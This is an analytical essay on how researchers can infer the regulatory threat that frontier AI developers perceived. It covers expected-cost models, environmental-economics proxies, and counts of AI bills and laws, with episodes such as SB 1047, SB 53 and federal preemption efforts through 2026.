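# Measuring the regulatory threat AI developers perceived

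## What perceived regulatory threat is and why it has to be inferred

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, take many safety measures that no law required when they began. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, give outside evaluators access, and publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since published their own.

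A company may adopt a safeguard, meaning any measure that reduces the risks of its AI, for many reasons. Its staff may believe in it, customers may ask for it, or the company may expect binding law. Perceived regulatory threat quantifies the last reason. It is the cost that a company, at a given date, expects future binding rules to impose on it. Economists have looked for its effects in other industries for decades. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, cite work going back to 1990 on how oil companies, and later credit card issuers and drug makers, set prices when legislation or price controls seemed possible. The practical worry for AI is that any safeguards that depend on the expectation of law may not outlast it.

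### The definition

For one company at one date, and one possible rule, the threat is

T = p × C / (1 + r)^d

where p is the probability the company gives to the rule, C is what it expects the rule to cost it (compliance staff, delayed releases, fines), d is the number of years before those costs arrive, and r is the annual rate at which the company discounts the future. A 30% chance of a $100 million rule comes to $30 million if the rule would bite at once, and to about $25 million if it is two years off and the company discounts at 10% a year. With several bills pending, the company adds up the terms and allows for overlap, since a national law might override the state laws it was also worrying about.

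All of these numbers are the company's own estimates, and its estimate of a law's chances can differ from the actual chance. If a developer's lawyers give a bill a 60% chance of passing, the developer will act on that estimate, even if every experienced observer of that legislature would have said 10%. A later outcome, such as a veto in September, is poor evidence of what executives believed in June. The cost of a law also differs between companies. A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework costs little to a developer that already has one, so two companies can agree on the odds of a bill and still face quite different threats.

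No developer has published a dated series of estimates of the regulatory threat it perceived, and some may never have made any. Within one company, the general counsel and the head of policy may have held different views at the same time. Most of what they wrote down is confidential, and companies make public statements with their effect on legislators, investors and customers in mind. Outsiders cannot observe the perceived threat directly, so they have to infer it from proxies, which are observable things that stand in for it.

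### Forestalling, preparing and shaping

A threat can lead to a safeguard by three routes, and the same arithmetic can show that one is worthwhile and rule out another. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and the threat is the rule with a 30% chance and a $100 million cost, ignoring delay.

Forestalling means adopting safeguards to make a law less likely. If the safeguard cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, the law's expected cost drops from $30 million to $20 million. The company spends $5 million to save an expected $10 million, so it adopts the safeguard.

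Preparing means adopting safeguards early because a law is expected anyway. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing, and a safeguard would not change that chance but would cut a company's later adjustment costs by $10 million. The company saves that money only if the law passes, so the expected saving is $3 million. If adopting the safeguard now costs more than that, the company waits.

Shaping means adopting safeguards so that a coming law will copy them. Suppose legislators would write the company's existing practice into the bill, reducing the law's cost to the company from $100 million to $80 million. The safeguard is then worth 30% of the $20 million saving, or $6 million, which is slightly more than it costs.

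The level of the threat matters much more for preparing than for forestalling. With these numbers, preparing pays once the company puts the chance of the law above 50%. Forestalling pays whenever the safeguard lowers that chance by more than five percentage points, and a drop from 90% to 80% is worth as much as one from 30% to 20%. Even a perfect measure of p would therefore not show how far a company's own conduct can move p, which is what a company trying to forestall the law most needs to know. Doing both also saves slightly less than the sum of the separate savings. A safeguard that cut the chance from 30% to 20% and the adjustment cost by $10 million would save $12 million, not $13 million, because preparation is worth less when the law is less likely.

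Formal models exist for all three. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models polluters who make voluntary agreements with a regulator under the threat of legislation. How much they agree to clean up depends on how probable the legislation is. For shaping, *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two competing firms, in which the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard. The regulator responds with a weaker standard, and social welfare falls. So a company can publicly welcome a law and still gain by acting before the standard is set.

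A firm that could comply cheaply also has a reason to hold back. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that doing a lot voluntarily lowers the risk of regulation, but also reveals how cheap compliance is and may attract stricter enforcement if a law passes anyway. Such a firm might do very little while taking the threat quite seriously.

The motives lead to different expectations about timing:

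| Motive | When safeguards appear | If the threat fades | Once the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | While a bill is live and its fate is open | Companies let them lapse | Companies fall back to what the law requires |
| Preparing | When passage looks likely, or between passage and the date the law applies | Companies cancel planned measures and may keep those already paid for | They stay, because the law requires them |
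| Shaping | Before legislators settle the text | They lose their point, unless another legislature is drafting | They stay where the law copied them |

Sunk costs make the third column harder to interpret. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons costs less to keep than it did to build, so a company might keep it long after the reason for building it has gone. Promises about the future are better evidence, since the company hasn't yet paid most of the cost of keeping them.

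Anthropic's revision of its safety framework in February 2026 shows how hard it is to infer perceived threat from a real case. Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that such frameworks would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws", which is close to an explicit statement of shaping. That hope was partly met, since California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice now require developers to publish frameworks. But the company also listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for restructuring the policy, along with requirements too hard to meet alone and ambiguous evidence about the risks. Williams and Freund report that it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, but lowered none of its existing protections. A fading federal threat would produce roughly that pattern, but so would new state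 laws that require less than the old policy promised, or ordinary competition. The company's account was also written in retrospect, covering two and a half years, and it indicates which way the threat moved but not how large it was.

### Toxic releases and conservation groups

Environmental economists faced the same problem with polluting firms. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) is a good model for handling it because the paper provides both a theory of forestalling and a proxy to test that theory.

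In their theory, people who want less pollution have to organise and lobby to get a law passed, which is worth the trouble only if the law would be a large enough improvement on what firms already do. Firms can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily cutting pollution until a law would add too little to justify the effort. If they succeed, the public gets some of the benefit and nobody spends money on a political fight.

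Two of the three, Lyon and Maxwell, later expressed the idea in a few lines of algebra in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004). In their model, an industry can cut pollution by an amount V, at a cost of V squared. An environmental group can then pay k to campaign for a law that would require a cut of M = 1/2, and the law passes with probability p. Campaigning gains the group p × (M − V) on average, so it doesn't campaign if V is at least M − k/p. The industry compares the cost of cutting pollution by M − k/p with the expected cost of doing nothing, which is p × M squared.

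Voluntary action can appear, vanish and return as the threat of a law rises. Suppose k is 0.05. When the law has a 15% chance, a cut of 0.17 keeps the group from campaigning. That cut costs the industry 0.028, against an expected 0.038 from waiting, so the industry acts. At 50%, it would need a cut of 0.40, which costs 0.16 against 0.125, so it does nothing. At 90%, the required cut is 0.44, which costs 0.198 against 0.225, and the industry acts again. Lyon and Maxwell also let the industry be unsure how much a campaign would cost the group, and found that more uncertainty can increase voluntary action. They offered this as one explanation of why American companies were cutting greenhouse gases in 2004, when the Bush administration had flatly rejected mandatory limits. A weak correlation between a threat measure and AI safeguards could therefore mean either that the threat did not matter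 or that its effect was not linear.

The 2000 study used data on toxic releases in US states from 1988 to 1992. Nobody had recorded how likely companies thought tougher rules were, so Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a proxy. Where more people belong to such groups, a campaign is cheaper to run and more likely to succeed. They found that firms cut toxic releases faster in states with more members, as the theory predicts.

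Membership could easily reflect something else, though. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) examines the alternatives using data on individual firms and some of the earlier study's state data. It studies the 33/50 program, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The program began in 1991, during the period the earlier study covered, so it is another possible reason for releases to fall in those years. A 1% rise in a state's Sierra Club membership per head was associated with a rise of 1.4% to 2.4% in participation and a fall of about 0.3% in releases, though the estimate for releases is only weakly significant.

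Of the rival explanations, appeal to green consumers had the least support, since firms that sold directly to the public were no likelier to join. Firms in industries that activists were boycotting did join more often, at least in the fullest version of the analysis. The best-supported rival was lighter enforcement of existing laws. A recent enforcement action made a firm about 12 percentage points likelier to join, and by 1995 participation had cut inspections of a firm's facilities by a cumulative 37%. Facilities in high-membership states also had fewer inspections and, less certainly, more enforcement actions. The link between membership and voluntary action remains when all these factors are in the equation, which supports using membership as a proxy. But membership may partly reflect how a state treats polluters now rather than the laws they fear later.

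A specific proposed rule is a cleaner proxy. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, followed 199 metal-finishing plants, 65 of them members of a voluntary program, while the EPA worked on new wastewater limits. The agency proposed the limits in 1995, issued a tougher version in 2001, and exempted metal finishers from the final rule in 2003. The threat was associated with lower emissions among both members and non-members, while the program itself added little over the whole period. Frontier AI bills resemble the proposed limits more than they resemble Sierra Club membership, because they have dates and named targets. But the plants might have cut emissions either to forestall the rule or to prepare for it, and Brouhle and colleagues mention both possibilities. The exemption doesn't settle which, because the EPA's stated reason was that the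 rule would have closed half of the industry's job shops, not that the plants had cleaned up.

### Just enough to deter

Suijs and Wielhouwer model firms that can act differently from one another, unlike the firms in the 2000 model, which all act in step. Their paper is purely theoretical and concerns disclosure, which is also much of what SB 53 requires of AI developers. Two firms compete for an investor's money, and each chooses how accurate its reports will be, from 1/2 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (fully revealing). A regulator then imposes full disclosure only if the investor would gain more than the rule costs.

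For risky investments, those with less than an even chance of success, the firms mostly disclose just enough to make the regulator indifferent between regulating and not. They have to disclose more when the rule would cost less to impose. If regulation is expensive, both firms can prevent it with the same modest disclosure. If it is less expensive, they can prevent it only if one firm discloses much more and the other relies on that disclosure. If it is less expensive still, only full disclosure would be enough, and the regulator imposes the rule. Safer investments are an exception, because the leading firm may disclose everything, which leaves investors better off under the threat than they would be under the rule.

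If AI developers behave at all like this, the extent of their safeguards reflects what legislators would accept instead of a law, which can stay the same while the threat rises or falls. A developer without a safety framework may also perceive as much threat as a rival with one, but leave the rival to bear the expense of preventing legislation. Counting adopters would then wrongly suggest that the two companies perceive different levels of threat.

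### Five tests for a proxy

Conservation-group membership worked well as a proxy, but it does not clearly pass most of the tests below. The same tests apply to bills, securities filings, lobbying reports, polls and share prices.

1. Does it track probability, cost or both? Membership bears on the chance that a campaign succeeds. It carries almost no information about what the resulting law would cost a given plant.
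2. Is it specific to a company? Every firm in a state gets the same figure. Innes and Sam averaged it over the states where each firm had plants, which produces a number for each firm but adds no knowledge of what its managers thought.
3. How fine are its dates? Yearly figures suit a five-year study of chemical plants. A developer's view of a bill can change in the afternoon of a committee vote.
4. What else moves it? For membership the list includes state enforcement and boycotts, and probably income and education.
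5. Could safeguards move it? This is reverse causation, where the supposed effect changes the supposed cause. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials in which modest voluntary environmental programs put all three groups off seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. If AI safeguards work the same way, a low reading after companies adopt them may mean that forestalling succeeded, and it will look just like a threat that was never there.

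### Regulatory episodes, 2019 to 2026

Any dated proxy needs to be checked against events. These should include voluntary commitments, even though they bind no one, because governments negotiated them and companies could read them as a first step towards law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts 15 companies that made such commitments in 2023. The commitments were a light burden because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, there is no forum where the developers must justify their safety decisions.

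- February 2019: President Trump signs Executive Order 13859, which tells US agencies to reduce barriers to AI.
- February 2020: The European Commission publishes a white paper that floats binding rules for high-risk AI.
- April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggests licensing powerful models at a US Senate hearing.
- July 2023: The White House announces the first voluntary commitments by AI companies.
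- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which makes developers of the largest models report safety test results.
- December 2023: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including duties for general-purpose models.
- February 2024: SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for frontier developers, enters the California legislature.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
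- August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order and signs Executive Order 14179, which directs agencies to undo measures taken under it.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- July 2025: The Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
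- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- August 2026: The Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models begins, on the AI Act's original timetable.

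## Bills, hearings and votes

Bills are the easiest proxy to collect because each has a date, a sponsor and a published text, and anyone can follow its progress. The raw number of bills is already common shorthand for regulatory pressure. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills when he argued that the states were heading in fifty directions at once. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counters that only 26 bills became laws directly regulating AI companies in 2025. A frontier developer's lawyers would have worried about far fewer than 1,200 bills, and quite possibly fewer than 26.

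### How many bills, and how many laws

The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 171 in 2023 to 221 in 2024, almost three times the 2022 number, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Four of the 2024 bills, or 1.8%, passed both chambers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running tally by MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, lists 107 bills in Congress for 2024. Stanford's count is about twice as high, although Congress publishes every bill and both trackers had the same documents to work from.

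States pass many more AI laws a year than they did in 2016, though counts differ. Stanford HAI found one in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives fewer than 10 for 2020 and 150 for 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives lower figures, 99 for 2024 and 144 for 2025. For 2025, Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports 159 from the count he oversees at New York University, while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, put the number at roughly 100.

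The trackers disagree mostly because they define an AI law differently. Stanford HAI includes a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". That rule is easy to apply consistently, but it includes a $1.26 billion Massachusetts spending law because $25 million of the money was for AI in state government. It also leaves out laws that regulate the technology under another name. MultiState covers a wider range of subjects, including study commissions, driverless cars, facial recognition and tax money for AI investment. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) publishes a narrower series for bills aimed at the private sector. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan) gives the totals for that series as 86 bills in 2023 and 589 in 2025. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free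 State Foundation, 2026) reports that NCSL's count of all AI bills in 2025 was over 1,000.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bills, MultiState | under 200 | 634 or 635 | 1,208 | – |
| State bills, NCSL, from Free State Foundation | – | – | over 1,000 | over 800 by March |
| State bills aimed at the private sector, NCSL, from Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | 86 | – | 589 | – |
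| State laws, Stanford HAI | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| State laws, MultiState | – | 99 | 144 | – |
| State laws, Brennen | – | – | 159 | 109 by 1 July |

The figures also change after publication. In November 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 1,136 bills and 136 laws for the year, which ended with 1,208 and 144. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition counted 27 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2024. After a change of method, the next edition counted only 25, even though it covered an additional year, 2025. Anyone who combines figures from two trackers, or from two editions of the same one, risks mistaking a difference in counting method for a change in legislation.

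### Introductions rose faster than laws

The enactment rate, the share of introduced bills that become law, fell from 15.6% in 2024 (99 of 634) to 11.9% in 2025 (144 of 1,208), according to MultiState's figures. The number of bills introduced rose by 91%, while the number enacted rose by 45%. A company that judged the threat by new bills would have perceived about twice as much growth as one that judged it by new laws.

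The rates are rough. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts such a pair as two introductions but one law, which lowers the rate. In 2026, 23 states let unfinished bills carry over from the year before, so some 2025 bills that seemed to have failed were still pending. Taking the numerator from one tracker and the denominator from another would be worse. Dividing Stanford HAI's 150 laws by NCSL's 589 private-sector bills, for example, gives a meaningless 25%.

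The legislative calendar also affects the counts, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. These four states passed 31 of the 150 laws of 2025, including 12 in Texas, based on subtracting the state totals in one Stanford edition from those in the next. The other 46 states passed about 119, fewer than the 131 of 2024. On Stanford HAI's definition, the whole increase therefore came from states that had not held a regular session the year before.

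The 2026 figures need the same adjustment. Brennen found that 29 states had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July, against 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025, and he suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states acting. That is possible, but the four states with no regular session in 2026 could explain four of the ten missing states and, based on Stanford HAI's figures, more than the whole drop in laws. Legislators introduced more bills than in 2025, a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

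### Few of the laws bind frontier developers

MultiState sorts the 144 laws of 2025 by whom they bind. Twenty-seven contain no mandate and do things like set up a study group. Another 22 bind only government agencies, and 67 deal with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or spread them. The remaining 28, about a fifth of the total, impose specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of these are narrow. For example, one requires food delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a human, and an Oregon law prohibits using the title "nurse" for software.

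Only two of the 144 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are safety laws for frontier developers. That is about one for every 600 bills introduced. A few of the other laws also affect these companies. For example, California's AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and a developer that expects lawsuits might fear that more than a duty to publish a document. Two is therefore a minimum for the number of laws that developers might see as a threat, but the true number is still very small compared with the 1,208 bills introduced.

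The number of states with laws on catastrophic risks from the largest models is growing slowly. In early 2026, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan listed six more states with bills on these risks. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed one more state with such a law, Illinois, whose SB 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028. California passed two further bills in 2026 to set up a system of independent verifiers, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. Connecticut adopted only the protections for whistleblowers.

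These laws overlap, so adding up their costs would exaggerate the threat. A Massachusetts bill copied the California text, and New York agreed to amend its law to be nearly identical. A company that already complies in California would pay little more to comply in either state. The Illinois audits would add to the cost. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one, reasoning, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, that a few large states can set a national standard in practice. A company might think such a law is almost certain and still expect it to cost little, or even consider the cost worthwhile to avoid fifty different versions.

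### Weighting a bill

The expected number of relevant laws is a better measure than the raw count of bills. It excludes bills that would not bind frontier developers and adds up the estimated chances that each remaining bill becomes law. For example, one legislature might have two relevant bills, both just introduced, with a 3% chance each, while another has one relevant bill on the governor's desk with a 50% chance. The expected number of laws is 0.06 in the first legislature and 0.5 in the second. The raw count makes the first look twice as threatening, even though the second is about eight times as likely to produce a relevant law.

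Three per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a bill in Congress will become law. *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (Nay, 2017) covers nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (3.6%) became law. State bills become law more often, at an average rate of just under 15% according to MultiState.

A bill's sponsor and committee help to show whether its chances are better or worse than average. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, predicted which bills in the House of Representatives would get out of committee, where most bills fail. Their basic model used facts available on the first day, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, sat on the committee or chaired it. Adding the words of the bill made the predictions more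 accurate. Nay found that facts about a bill's sponsor and setting predict its fate better than its text does when it is introduced, but that the text predicts better once the latest version is used. Combining the two always works best. So it makes sense to look mainly at who is behind an AI bill early in a session, and to read the amendments later.

Neither model can be trained on a large sample of frontier AI bills, since there have been a few dozen at most. Both also use only a bill's own outcome, so they miss provisions that become law inside another bill. That is a serious gap in Congress, where large defence or budget bills often include measures that could not pass alone. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) showed, using the health care law of 2010, that such provisions can be traced by matching passages of text.

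A bill's burden on developers needs to be estimated separately from its chance of passing, because the burden can fall as the chance rises if sponsors make concessions to win votes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was sweeping when introduced, but legislators had removed most of its duties for private companies by the time it passed in 2025. A tracker that recorded only the bill's stage would have shown the threat rising steadily to 100%, even as the bill's requirements shrank.

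### SB 1047, stage by stage

California's SB 1047 is the best case for measuring the threat developers perceived, because it directly targeted frontier developers and reached the governor. It would have required safety testing before the release of the largest models and let the state's attorney general sue over harm. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat in a legislature with large Democratic majorities, introduced it on 7 February 2024.

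The bill's chance of becoming law, as of each date, is the product of its chances of clearing each remaining hurdle. If it has a 60% chance of getting through the committees in each chamber, a 90% chance in each chamber's floor votes, and a 50% chance of getting past the governor, its chance at introduction is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 15%, close to the average for state bills. These chances are illustrative, as are the costs of $100 million for the original bill and $70 million after the August amendments.

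| Date in 2024 | Event | Chance of becoming law | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | 15% | $15 million |
| 16 May | It leaves its last Senate committee | 24% | $24 million |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32 to 1 | 27% | $27 million |
| 15 August | It leaves its last Assembly committee, with amendments | 45% | $32 million |
| 29 August | Both chambers have passed the final text | 50% | $35 million |
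| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes it | 0% | $0 |

The lopsided Senate vote adds only three points to the bill's chances, because a bill that reaches the floor in Sacramento nearly always passes. The committee stage in August adds 18. Yet the threat rises by only about $5 million that day, because the amendments dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Different odds would change the numbers, but passing a difficult stage would still raise a bill's chances more than passing an easy one, even if the easy one draws more attention.

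The 50% chance that the governor would sign is a judgement. Newsom vetoed about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so an average bill had a much better chance of being signed. But he had not committed himself on SB 1047, and on 17 September he said in public that he was worried about its effect on the industry. A sensible company would have lowered its estimate that day, although the bill was still at the same stage. Betting odds can pick up such changes between stages for a prominent bill like this one.

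The zero in the last row misrepresents what companies believed in October. The veto killed one bill, but its sponsor could introduce another, and he did. Newsom also commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which proposed safety and transparency rules. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. An index built only from live bills would show no threat in California for the last three months of 2024, when a developer could reasonably have expected another attempt within the year. One remedy is to keep a small weight on a failed bill while its sponsor and supporters remain in office.

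### Moves that lower the threat

Federal preemption, a national law or policy that overrides state laws, can reduce the threat from every state at once. Suppose the pending state bills pose a threat of $35 million, and a company sees a 40% chance that Congress will override them all and put nothing in their place. The threat falls to $21 million, even though nothing has changed in the states. An index of state bills therefore needs a discount for preemption that varies over time.

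In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Gundani (2025) recalls in *AI Regulation and Federalism* that the moratorium briefly looked likely to become law. Parts of the technology industry welcomed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Developers' expectations of state regulation probably fell in June and recovered within days. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) noted that the moratorium's collapse returned attention to the states. Eight days after the vote, Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a much smaller bill, to require large developers to publish their safety protocols. The vote was not the only cause, since the expert report had given him the material for the expansion. The likelihood and cost of a California law both rose that week, but a count of new bills would not have shown the change.

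Senators who favoured preemption, including Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, joined the 99 to 1 vote to strip it after a compromise failed. The margin therefore overstates support for state regulation. By November, Sacks and the House majority leader were trying to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). That attempt also failed, but anyone who had set the chance of preemption at zero in July would have had to raise it within five months.

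President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. Stanford HAI notes that it left room for state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchasing. An order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on whether the government carried out the threats. By September 2026 the government had filed no lawsuits and the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines, according to MultiState.

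Informal pressure seems to have had more effect. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed a bill for frontier developers with penalties capped at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026). The White House sent a one-line memo opposing the bill as unfixable, and the bill never came to a vote, NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) found Republicans in several other states holding back for fear of angering the administration. Illinois, which Democrats control, passed its frontier law with almost unanimous support from both parties. The discount for preemption should therefore be larger for a bill in a Republican state than for one in California or New York, at least while the bill is pending.

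Brennen looked for that pattern in the laws and found little of it. By July 2026, about 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control, and the states with the most federal broadband money at stake did not stand out in any simple way. But his data cover AI laws of every kind, including the chatbot and child safety laws that the order had left alone, so they are a weak test for frontier bills. Only a handful of frontier bills existed, and the one in Utah failed, as the White House wanted.

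The November 2026 elections raised the odds of stronger state AI safety laws, and most of that change came on election night, before legislators had filed any bills. Democrats gained more than 500 state legislative seats and full control of six more states, and MultiState expects stronger safety laws in several states as a result. In Texas, where Democrats won the governorship and the House, legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November for a session that starts in January 2027.

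### The proposals in Congress

Preemption could also come with federal duties, which would replace one threat to companies with another. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to override some state laws in exchange for supporting child safety and deepfake bills. Leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft from that month.

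*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

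These proposals deserve very low weights if they are judged only by their stage. Most trackers would leave out a discussion draft because it is not yet a bill. But a delayed release could cost a frontier developer far more than a duty to publish a document. If requiring approval before release would cost a company $1 billion, a 3% chance of that requirement has an expected cost of $30 million, the same as a 30% chance of a law costing $100 million. An index of expected laws would give the second ten times the weight of the first. When bills' effects differ this much, estimating the cost matters more than getting the probability exactly right, and the cost is harder to estimate from outside the company.

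### Hearings

Hearings measure attention more than the chance of a law. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. However, the total gives more weight to hearings with more witnesses, and it counts testimony on military AI the same as testimony on licensing. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke on the general governance of AI and 74 on national security and defence.

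The mix of witnesses has also changed. Industry's share rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the current one, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. More company witnesses could mean that legislators are putting companies under pressure, or that companies have become the main source of advice on what the law should be. Pressure would raise the threat companies perceive and an advisory role would lower it, but the witness count can't distinguish between them.

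The 2023 hearings were a poor predictor of federal law. They were the high point of the series, but Congress has still not passed a safety law for frontier developers. The AI law it passed in 2025, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. With only nine years of data and very few laws to predict, no statistical test would show much. But a company that raised its estimate of federal regulation in line with the witness count would have been badly wrong by 2025.

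Committees often hold hearings without any bill in front of them. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argued in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995) that chairs use such hearings to claim an issue before a rival committee does. By that account, a new subject that no committee controls yet, as AI was in 2023, should attract many hearings whether or not Congress is close to passing a law.

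A hearing can also take the place of a law. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members gain support from voters by taking public positions, even when nothing comes of them. Questioning a chief executive on television lets them do this with little effort or political risk, whereas writing a licensing statute takes months and makes enemies. When Sam Altman suggested licensing at the Senate hearing of May 2023, his company was practically inviting senators to legislate, but no licensing law followed. That autumn the Senate's leaders held nine closed forums on AI with executives and critics, which were not formal hearings and led to a policy roadmap rather than a bill.

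Hearings still have some use as a proxy, because an executive due to testify may well feel threatened that week and may want a new safeguard to point to. A hearing on a named bill, like those on SB 1047 in Sacramento, is also a stage in the bill's progress and belongs in the stage weights. General hearings are better kept as a separate series that measures attention.

### Proposed rules as a measure of threat

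*Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) studied whether large American companies disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions and climate strategies to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme run on behalf of investors. It measured threat by proposed state regulations. Companies were more likely to disclose when states had proposed rules for their own industry, and also when the proposals targeted other industries. Shareholder resolutions had a similar effect, both on the company that received one and on others in its industry.

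The outcome is close to the one that matters for AI, since publishing a safety framework is also voluntary disclosure. The effect of rules for other industries suggests that bills on chatbots or social media could push a frontier developer to act, so dropping every bill that doesn't bind such developers may lose useful information. A researcher could keep two series, one for bills aimed at frontier developers and one for AI bills generally, and compare how closely safeguards follow each.

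The method does not transfer easily to AI developers, however. Reid and Toffel could compare companies that faced different proposals at the same time. Nearly all the leading US frontier developers are based in California and sell everywhere, so the same few bills threaten them all at once. Their exposure differs mainly because of thresholds in the bills. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a company just below that line has a different stake in the law from one far above it. With so few companies, researchers must mostly compare changes over time, and a new bill may coincide with a new model, a scandal or an election.

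### Rules that never were bills

Agencies can also impose rules on companies under powers they already have. Stanford HAI counted 25 federal AI regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The count barely changed in 2025, at 58, although the new administration had set out to deregulate. It includes rules that loosen requirements as well as rules that tighten them, so it is a poor measure of threat unless someone reads the rules and separates the two kinds.

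The most disruptive federal action so far against a frontier developer's models came from the executive branch, not a legislature. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Congress had granted the export-control powers years earlier for other purposes, and no pending bill had proposed using them this way.

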